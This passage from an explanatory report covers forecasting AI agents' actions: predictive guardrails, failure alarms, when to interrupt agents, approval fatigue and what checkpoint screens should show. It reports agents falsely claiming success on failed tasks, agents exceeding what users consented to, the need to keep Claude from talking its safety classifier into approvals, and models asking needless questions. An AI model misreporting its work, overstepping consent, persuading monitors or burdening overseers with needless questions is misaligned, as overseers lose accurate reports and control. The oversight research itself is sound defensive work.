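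For the other 60% of patients, there is no evidence of how either treatment works once their blood pressure is good. Treatment 1 could work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The system may believe anything within those ranges. Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose, so the system isn't even weakly predictable.

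Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this. In a simple case like this one, an observer can rule out an action only if its best possible average result is worse than the worst possible average result of some other action. If 90% of past patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would have been 90–100% for treatment 1 and 45–55% for treatment 2, so the observer could be sure the system would choose treatment 1.

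Suppose a shop's AI agent has handled hundreds of tickets, each from a customer complaining about their only late order, and refunded that order each time. This fits the rule "refund the order in the complaint", but it also fits "refund every late order". More tickets like these won't show which rule the agent follows, but a ticket from a customer who has two late orders and complains about only one could.

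The theorem covers forecasts from behaviour alone. The agent's plan, reasoning or internal state might show which rule it is using. The shop could also test the agent on an invented ticket with two late orders, which would give some evidence of how it acts in that unfamiliar situation.

### Showing forecasts to people

No 2026 study appears to have tested whether showing human overseers an agent's predicted tool calls helps them intervene more effectively. In the closest studies, people saw actions the agent was taking or had already taken. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent that let them inspect its work and intervene at each step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of how people check records of an agent's actions.

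A forecaster's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much it would help an overseer. A forecaster that is right about two-thirds of the time could even do harm if people rely on it too much, as they seemed to with moderately uncertain forecasts in Goillau's ingot experiment. The risk is greater if the display shows the most likely guess without a probability.

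## Forecasting harm and failure before an action runs

A forecast of the next tool call doesn't show whether the call would do harm, so developers have built separate checks for that. A predictive guardrail forecasts the consequences of each pending action and warns about or blocks those that look dangerous. A failure alarm monitors the whole run and warns when failure is likely.

### How a predictive guardrail works

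Many guardrails judge an action only by its immediate effects, so they miss harm that comes later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes log files, which breaks nothing at the time but leaves a later audit unable to trace what happened. It also describes an observed case in which an agent setting up a project changed the version of Python that the operating system relied on. The change looked like a harmless upgrade, but it broke other software, and the repair could require reinstalling the system.

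SafePred is a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its world model is a language model with detailed instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes to delete old logs. SafePred would work like this:

1. Before the run, a language model turns the organisation's safety documents into a list of rules, such as "keep all records needed for audits". SafePred adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's goal.
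2. The world model receives the pending action, the current screen, the user's request, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. It describes the short-term effect: the files disappear and there is more free space.
4. It describes the long-term effect, including any obstacles that would be hard to undo: a future auditor will have no record of what happened.
5. It lists the rules that the action would break and explains why. SafePred turns this into a risk score.
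6. If the score is 0.7 or lower, the action runs. If it is higher, SafePred blocks the action and the world model suggests a safer one, such as deleting temporary files. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

Foresight is especially valuable here because deleting the logs would destroy the evidence for a retrospective review.

The world model doesn't simulate the steps between the deletion and the audit. Chen and colleagues considered long simulations unreliable, partly because the environment can change or an attacker can interfere at any point. The long-term prediction is therefore a general judgement about where an action might lead. It also depends on the rules, so if none of them mentions audit records, deleting the logs may look like good progress on the task.

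In one test, an agent had to run a script that needed an administrator's password. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt, that the login would probably fail, and that the made-up password might end up in a log. It gave the action a risk score of 0.8 and blocked it. The agent then waited for the user to enter the real password.

### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, using an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave on its own or follow malicious instructions planted in a file or message. WASP consists of web tasks with planted instructions. The researchers compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against rules but doesn't predict their later consequences.

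| | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: agent followed the safety rules | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm: agent completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP: agent followed the safety rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: agent completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

The agent completed more tasks with SafePred, probably because the advice also helped it with ordinary mistakes. When it kept trying to create the same bookmark folder, for example, SafePred's advice was to check the bookmark manager instead. On OS-Harm, runs with SafePred used 86% more tokens than runs without a guardrail and took about three times as long.

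These results are weaker evidence for long-term prediction. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The agent followed the rules on 41 of them without a guardrail, on all 44 with SafePred, and on 41 when the researchers removed long-term prediction from SafePred, so the measured safety benefit of long-term prediction is three tasks. The 35% completion rate that the paper gives for the long-term tasks is actually the figure for all 100 tasks. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

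Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms. They also had several guardrails label individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labeled 90.6% of the steps correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. A model that judged the steps without predicting their consequences labeled 89.4% correctly and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the safe ones.

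### Why most warnings can be false alarms

A false-positive rate of about 5% sounds low, but harmful actions are usually rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pending actions are harmful, and that a predictor flags 70% of the harmful ones and 5% of the safe ones:

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 63 flags are right, so the predictor's precision is 22%. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, because it is right about 14 harmful actions and 931 safe ones. A predictor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but miss every harmful action.

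In general, if a share π of actions is harmful, the predictor catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If only 2 actions in 1,000 were harmful, precision would fall to about 3%. In the original example, catching all 20 harmful actions would raise precision only to 29%, because the 49 false alarms would remain. With 70% recall, the predictor could wrongly flag no more than 1.4% of safe actions if half its flags were to be right.

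A predictor with 22% precision may still be useful. An overseer who reads the 63 flagged actions finds 14 of the 20 harmful ones without reading the other 937 actions. Whether that justifies 49 unnecessary interruptions depends on how disruptive an interruption is and how much harm it might prevent. An automatic guardrail doesn't take up a person's time, but it can still slow the agent down. If each run has 20 actions, a guardrail with 49 false alarms per 1,000 actions blocks about one safe action per run.

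### Three ways to use a prediction

A guardrail's effect also depends on what the agent does with its predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with a world model that works much like SafePred's. They compared three levels of involvement:

- **No prediction:** the agent acts without a world model.
- **Optional prediction:** the agent may ask the world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
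- **Required prediction:** the world model checks actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent has to propose another, which also needs a check.

Four models took part, each acting both as the agent and as its own world model. They worked in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with limits on which tools and data an agent may use and what it may share. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. These are the scores out of 100 for the digital workflows:

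| Agent's model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: required | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

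Required prediction made all four agents safer on these workflows, by 3 to 10 points. It also lowered task completion by about 8 points for GLM and about 5 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Optional prediction made two agents slightly safer and the other two slightly less safe.

Requiring predictions was less successful on the household tasks. The share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and by 1.5 percentage points or less for the other two agents. Three of the four agents also completed fewer tasks, and the fourth, Qwen, completed the same share as before.

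The agents in this study completed most of their tasks without help, while the GPT-4o agent in the SafePred study completed only 22% of its tasks on OS-Harm. That may be why SafePred's advice improved task completion so much more.

The extra checks used many more tokens. On the digital workflows, the average task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with optional predictions and 850,000 with required ones, which is 6.3 times as many as without predictions. On the household tasks, required predictions raised token use to 3.2 times the level without them. *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes reducing computation by having a small recurrent network keep a running estimate of risk, so that the guardrail doesn't have to consult a large language model about every action.

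When prediction was optional, agents consulted the world model in only 25% to 47% of the digital runs and at most 16% of the household runs. In the digital runs, they changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a change from unsafe to safe in at most 20% of the relevant cases, and in none for GPT-5.6-Terra.

When Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the predictions for the Qwen agent, optional prediction still lowered the agent's safety score, and required prediction still raised it with a small loss of task completion.

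### Predicting risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recorded runs and seven models. Each model received the run so far and the pending action, then predicted whether either the pending action or a particular later one would be risky and which rules it would break. The later action could be up to five actions after the pending one in the digital workflows and up to two in the household tasks.

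Several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions when they had to look beyond the pending action, and they were worse at naming the rule involved. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions were safe and the models usually labelled them correctly. Developers who chose a world model by accuracy alone could therefore pick one that misses many risks.

The decline varied by model and was comparatively small for Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built to simulate the environments in which agents work. Having a model predict each intermediate step didn't reliably help. For the last of the six digital actions, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate with this method than when judging the risk directly, but it caught fewer of the risky actions.

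Later risks are harder to predict, partly because the model has to predict both what the agent will do and what effect that will have. The scoring was also strict about timing. If a model predicted that a private report would go public in two steps and the agent published it in three, the prediction counted as wrong. An overseer could still have used that warning, so the results may understate how useful longer forecasts are.

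### When wrong predictions still improved safety

To find out whether agents relied on what the predictions said, Zhao and colleagues altered them. These are the results for the Qwen agent on the digital workflows, with required checks in every row except the first:

| What the agent received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
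| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was safer with unrelated text than with a real explanation. The researchers kept the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the guardrail could still block the action, but the agent didn't learn why. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to have come from the blocking. The explanations still helped the agent complete tasks, since completion fell by more than 10 points without them.

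With reversed predictions, the guardrail blocked actions that the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. The agent finished very little, which probably gave it few chances to break a rule. Gemini got a perfect safety score but a completion score of 4.7. A high safety score therefore means little unless the agent also completes its tasks.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions, but the results for Gemini are a partial exception. Unrelated text made Gemini both less safe and less likely to complete its tasks. Its safety score also rose from 72.2 with normal predictions to 82.4 with results from a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where the guardrail could run the action and see what happened. Its completion score rose from 88.2 to 89.7. Some violations remained, because knowing the result of one action doesn't make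 the next one safe.

A prediction of no risk can also give an agent false confidence. In one run, an agent consulted the world model before filing a compliance report, because filing could not be undone. The world model predicted no risk and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

In another run, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, which the simulation did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. An overseer who saw only the second score would have had no reason to step in.

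### Alarms for runs that are going wrong

A guardrail that checks single actions may not detect that an agent is stuck. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for this kind of failure. The alarm uses telemetry, which is data about the run that the harness can record without access to the model's internals. The researchers tested it on 361 desktop tasks, 71 of which the agent failed. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of those 71 tasks, and it never reported a failure.

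At each step, CURA combines six signals into a score, Sₜ. One is how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "going in circles". Others include the number of tokens it writes, unusual changes on the screen and repeated visits to the same screens. The score is higher when the step looks less like the steps in successful runs. CURA then updates a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

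The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main test. A long series of moderately strange steps can reach it. If every step scored 2.5, the total would rise by 2 each time and set off the alarm at step 9. A single strange step with a score of 6 would not set off the alarm, because it would raise the total from zero to only 5.5. If the following steps scored 0, the total would be back to zero after 11 of them.

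The researchers set the threshold using successful runs only, so they didn't need labelled failures. Their method gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate will stay within a chosen limit, as long as new runs resemble the old ones. It doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect any particular share of failures.

| Limit on false alarms | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Median steps between alarm and end of run |
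|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

With the 10% limit, the alarm went off in 30 failed runs and about 19 successful ones, so about 61% of alarms were correct. That is much better than the 22% in the earlier example, mainly because a fifth of these runs failed, while only 2% of the actions in the example were harmful.

Much of CURA's success comes from picking up on run length, since failed runs tend to be long. In a stricter test with the same limit, it detected 41% of failures, compared with 34% for alarms that counted only tokens or steps. A developer who wants a simple alarm could start by counting tokens or steps.

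Kumar and colleagues also tested having a stronger model respond to the alarm. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with the 20% limit. The alarm went off in 38 runs, and the stronger model then gave the agent a short correction or made it replan. The agent completed 23 of the 70 tasks. They also reran 46 successful tasks that had set off the alarm the first time, and the agent failed 8 of them. Overall, the number of completed tasks rose from 290 to 305. They didn't rerun the tasks without help, so chance may explain some of the changes in both directions.

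Those 8 failures illustrate a more general risk. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that even a highly accurate predictor can lower an agent's success rate, because interruptions can derail runs that would have gone well. Ending runs early can also lower the success rate. In the CURA study, stopping at the alarm would have saved 27% of the steps but reduced the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%.

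CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It detected 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% on browser tasks and none on media-player or document tasks. The agent often failed those tasks quickly and confidently. The shop's mistaken refund would also be hard to detect, because the run is short, every call works, and the agent never seems confused. A rule that compares each refund with the accepted plan would be much more likely to catch it.

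The alarm also needs recalibrating when the agent changes. Its false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers gave the agent a stronger model for planning.

Other alarms have detected more failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports detecting 71% of failures with false alarms limited to 5%, though three of its four models were small and may fail in more obvious ways. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an alarm on past runs labelled only as successes or failures. With false alarms limited to 10%, it detected between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. It also predicted failure much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read the run so far and estimated the risk.

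### Hard tasks and late warnings

These detection rates can make alarms look more useful than they are, because an alarm may detect hard tasks instead of runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could give every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk without using any information from the runs.

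Across all 20 runs, this predictor has an AUROC of 0.90, so it usually ranks failed runs as riskier than successful ones. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. It would help a developer decide which task to watch, but it wouldn't help them choose which attempt at that task to interrupt.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same problem in real monitors. Early in a run, the monitors had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts at the same task. In a simulation with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents.

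CURA's tests had one main run per task, so they can't separate these two effects. Its risk estimate already had an AUROC of 0.69 before the agent took its first action, based on things like how long the agent spent checking whether the task was possible. The estimate therefore probably reflects task difficulty in part, which is still useful to an overseer deciding which runs to watch.

CURA's median of 31 steps can also mislead, because it measures the time from the alarm to the end of the run, and the agent may have made the decisive mistake well before the alarm. In that case, an overseer could still stop further work but could not prevent the mistake. To measure whether alarms come early enough for prevention, researchers have to mark when each failure began.

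De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, did this for a simpler failure, in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself. A rule that checked only whether a response had reached the maximum length had a nearly perfect AUROC but could never warn in time. Monitors that read the model's internal activations usually gave their first alarm before the repetition began in two of the three models, and after it began in the third.

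For some tasks, the information needed for a warning may not exist until late in the run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents doing web research and answering expert-level questions to state their confidence at every step. Their final confidence predicted success well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through the run no measure of uncertainty did better than 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their earlier confidence concerned an approach they no longer used. On one benchmark, they switched at least once in 87% of runs. Retrying a finished task when the agent's final confidence was low worked better than intervening during the run. Retrying is reasonable for research questions, but it would come too late to stop an agent from issuing a refund.

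## Choosing which actions to stop at and what to show

Holding every action for approval would take a lot of the overseer's time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Developers therefore have to choose a few actions to stop at and show the overseer enough to judge each one.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A stop is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of interrupting:

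p × q × L × (1 − r) > c

Here p is the chance that the pending action is a mistake, q is the chance that the overseer corrects a mistake, and L is the loss if the mistake goes ahead. A later review would recover a share r of that loss. The loss from interrupting, c, includes the overseer's time and the delay to the run.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a $200 refund. The refund has a 10% chance of being a mistake, the supervisor would correct a mistake 60% of the time, and an interruption costs $5. If a later review could recover none of the money, stopping prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × $200 = $12, for a net gain of $7. If a later review would recover 80% of the money, a mistake would lose the shop only $40. Stopping then prevents an average loss of $2.40, which is $2.60 less than the interruption costs.

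Whether to anticipate mistakes or audit for them afterward therefore depends largely on how reversible the action is. If none of the harm from a mistake can be undone, this stop is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above about 4%. If 80% of the harm can be undone, the chance has to be above about 21%. Since most pending actions are harmless, few reversible ones will reach that level.

A later review can recover a loss only if the reviewer finds the mistake. If the shop could get back 80% of a wrong refund but its reviewers find only half of the wrong refunds, r is 40%, and stopping the refund gains $2.20. An action that is easy to reverse can therefore still be worth stopping if nobody is likely to notice the mistake.

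A forecast gives a better estimate of p for each action, so the harness can stop at the riskier ones. Showing the overseer what the action will lead to may raise q. The formula leaves out the chance that an overseer rejects a good action or changes it for the worse, which developers should count as a drawback of stopping.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Tools that only read information run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that can block them.

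### Placing checks in a long run

Some mistakes cost nothing but time, because the agent can redo the work. The question is then how often to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. When a run went wrong, people usually went through the same four stages:

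1. **Confirm:** they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct:** they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that chooses when to ask the user to check. For each possible next check, it calculates

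expected time = confirm + P(no error) × rest + Σ P(first error at step m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + restₘ)

"Rest" is the expected time to finish after a successful check, and restₘ is the expected time to finish from just before step m. The sum covers every step since the last check. The model works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checks that give the shortest total time.

Suppose an agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds each and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, it redoes three steps, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake happens at step 8, checking after step 4 takes time without saving any.

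The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success or less, but only one check, at the end, when that chance was 99%. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the schedule had more checks there.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. People spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing problems and redoing work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because people had fewer steps to think about.

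Nearly all of the saving came from runs with early mistakes, where the extra checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks saved about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Every run in this comparison contained a mistake, but the researchers' reliability figures imply that about a third of runs would have none. The extra checks would only add time to those runs, so the average saving in normal use would probably be smaller.

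The study had no condition with regularly spaced checks, so it doesn't show how much the model's placement of checks mattered. In simulations, the model's schedules were only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency. A developer could probably get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks. Users may choose that number badly on their own, since participants expected simple tasks to need few checks, but agents often failed at the seemingly simple shopping task.

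These checks happen after the agent has acted, so they can save work but can't prevent an irreversible action. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. In the shop, the agent would stop before each refund, even if the supervisor checks its lookups only occasionally.

### Measuring which reviews help

To use the interruption rule, a developer has to know how much a review would help. Ordinary logs can be misleading about this. Overseers tend to review risky calls, so runs with reviewed calls may fail more often than others even if the reviews help.

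Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoid this problem by choosing at random. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the harness in effect tosses a coin to decide whether a reviewer checks the call or it runs directly. The researchers then compare how the runs end. They want to estimate

b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | h]

where h is the run so far, including the proposed call. Y(1) is the final result if the reviewer checks this call, and Y(0) is the result if the call runs directly. E means the average over many runs. Later calls still have random reviews in both cases.

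Nobody can observe the result of the same call both with and without review, but choosing at random which calls to review makes the two groups comparable on average. If 70% of tickets went well when a reviewer checked the order cancellation and 62% went well when nobody did, the estimated effect of review would be 8 percentage points.

Sawarni and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks, one with a customer-support agent for an online shop and one with an agent that operates a simulated phone. They tested agents based on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer, a stronger model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the user.

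| Agent and setting | Calls that gained from review | Calls with an unclear effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, online shop | Identifying the customer, reading order details, cancelling orders, changing items | Looking up products, changing the payment method |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, online shop | Reading account details | All lookups taken together |
| GPT-5 nano, simulated phone | Turning a date and time into a timestamp | All time and calculation calls taken together, converting seconds to hours and minutes |

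The gain was 6.9 points on a 100-point scale for timestamps (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6), but 1.8 points for all time and calculation calls together (−0.2 to 3.8). A developer who looked only at the broad category could miss the call that most needed review.

Sawarni and colleagues don't identify any call for which review clearly made results worse. But their estimates for rare calls are very uncertain, and the interval for converting seconds includes both large gains and large losses. They also made estimates for 49 overlapping groups of calls on the phone benchmark, so reviewing a few of these groups may look helpful by chance. They recommend confirming the promising groups in a separate experiment.

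Some of the gains came from reviewing calls that only read information. These calls can lead to irreversible actions, since an agent that looks up the wrong customer can go on to cancel the wrong order. The loss in the interruption rule should therefore include everything likely to follow from a call.

A measured effect can replace p × q × L in the rule. If reviewing cancellations makes tickets 8 percentage points more likely to go well, and a failed ticket costs $100, each review prevents an average loss of $8. If a later audit would recover 80% of that loss, the review is worth only $1.60. The measured effect also accounts for reviews that make things worse.

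The effects could be quite different with human reviewers, who get tired and may know less about the tools. A shop could run the same experiment with its own supervisors. Because about half the calls would run without review, the shop should start in a copy of its systems or with actions it can easily undo.

### Approval fatigue

Overseers can become less likely to correct mistakes during a run through approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to requests after approving many. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August, while users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them.

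To test whether people were still reading permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 143 of them (13.6%) caught it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* notes that people caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

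These rates would make a large difference to the stop in the $200 refund example:

| Reviewer | Chance of correcting a mistake | Average loss prevented | Net result after the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the example | 60% | $12.00 | +$7.00 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $3.40 | −$1.60 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $2.72 | −$2.28 |
| Tester after more than 50 prompts | 5% | $1.00 | −$4.00 |

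This is only an illustration, since the testers were judging commands, not refunds. But it shows why adding checkpoints can make oversight worse. Each unnecessary stop takes time and may make the overseer less likely to catch a mistake at the next one.

The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own code, because they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the results when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in auto mode doing well. Even so, the gap is very large. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people caught only six that auto mode missed. Having both review every command would have caught 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

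Auto mode does less well when the danger is less obvious. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The shop's second refund is a similar problem, because the customer asked for a refund only on the other order.

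Anthropic therefore doesn't recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode and human review can also work together. Auto mode returns each blocked action to Claude with a reason, and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user gets far fewer requests, and those that remain are more likely to matter.

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than these results suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10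 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A checkpoint system can help them save their attention for these requests by leaving out routine ones. But it shouldn't treat repeated approval as permission to stop asking, because people may have approved out of tiredness or time pressure, as Salerno and colleagues point out.

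Letting users set rules in advance may not be a good way to reduce the number of requests. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than asking people to approve each action or having a model review it. People had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

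Agents can also tire overseers with unnecessary questions. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave small language models simple, clear requests, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam when there was only one such draft. Four of the models asked an unnecessary question on 82% to 93% of these requests, and a fifth model did so on about 36%.

The researchers chose these five from 13 model families because they sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, so the figures don't show that agents in general ask too much.

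Asking such a model to change its behaviour may not help. In a simulation, adding an instruction to the prompt increased the overseer's workload. Four of the five models asked questions even when their internal activations represented the request as clear. Adjusting the activations in those cases removed most of the simulated workload. Developers without access to a model's activations could instead use a second model to filter out questions that the user has already answered.

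### What to show at a checkpoint

Once the harness has stopped an action, the overseer has to judge it from what is on the screen. A useful screen contains six items. Only the pending action has had a direct test on an agent's permission screen, and most people who saw a dangerous command there approved it. The evidence for the other items comes from different settings. For the shop's second refund, the screen might look like this:

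| Item | On the refund ticket | Tested at an agent's checkpoint? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending action | Refund $85 for order 1017 | Yes | Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Likely consequence | The shop pays $85 and can get it back only if the customer agrees | No | Mixed results when people supervised simulated robots and soldiers |
| Next few steps | E-mail the customer about both refunds, then finish | No | Forecasts of alarms made diagnoses faster but no more accurate |
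| Departures from the plan | The accepted plan has one refund, for order 1042 | No | Alerts helped coding agents when a stronger model gave advice |
| Confidence | 95% likely that the e-mail comes next | No | Showing uncertainty helped people reject wrong mission plans |
| Time left | The refund stays on hold until 5 p.m., then expires | No | None for time left by itself |

For this ticket, the departure from the plan is probably the most useful item to show, because everything else on the screen could look the same for a legitimate $85 refund. It should be near the top, next to the pending action.

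The harness should take the details of the pending action from the tool call, because an agent's description can be wrong. In the formative study by Zhou and colleagues, one agent listed a click on July 4 while its screenshot showed July 9. A description can also be persuasive, so Anthropic hides Claude's own messages from the auto mode classifier to keep Claude from talking it into approving an action. Anthropic found that including those messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching excessive actions. Human overseers could be persuaded in the same way, since people in earlier studies trusted flawed plans that looked logical.

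Salerno and colleagues suggest describing an action's likely consequence by showing whether and how the user can undo it. They haven't tested this, but it would give the overseer the information that matters most in the interruption rule. "Deletes 12 files, backup from 9 a.m. available" is more useful than a general warning that deleting files is risky.

The screen should state what each confidence figure refers to. An agent can be 95% likely to send an e-mail next even if the refund is wrong. If the forecaster can also estimate the chance that the refund is a mistake, the screen should show that separately. The list of next steps should be short, because forecasts become less reliable further ahead and the overseer has little time to read.

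The time left matters only if there is a deadline, such as a customer expecting an answer by 5 p.m. The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. For an irreversible action, the safer default is usually to let the request expire without taking the action, unless the delay would do more harm.

The screen should also let the overseer specify what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their refusals. The shop's supervisor could reject only this call, or rule out any compensation for order 1017 so that the agent doesn't offer the customer $85 in store credit instead.

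## Reviewing a finished run from its log

Checkpoints cover only a few of an agent's actions, and overseers miss some mistakes even at those points. Someone has to find the remaining mistakes afterwards, usually by reading the log.

### The advantages of waiting

A reviewer often knows how the run turned out. If the shop's accounts show $145 in refunds on a ticket about one $60 order, the reviewer knows there is a mistake to look for, while a supervisor at a checkpoint has to judge whether there is one. The reviewer also doesn't need to predict the agent's calls, because the log already shows them.

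A reviewer can compare the ticket with both refunds at once. The agent isn't waiting for an answer, so the reviewer has time to look up the order or ask a colleague.

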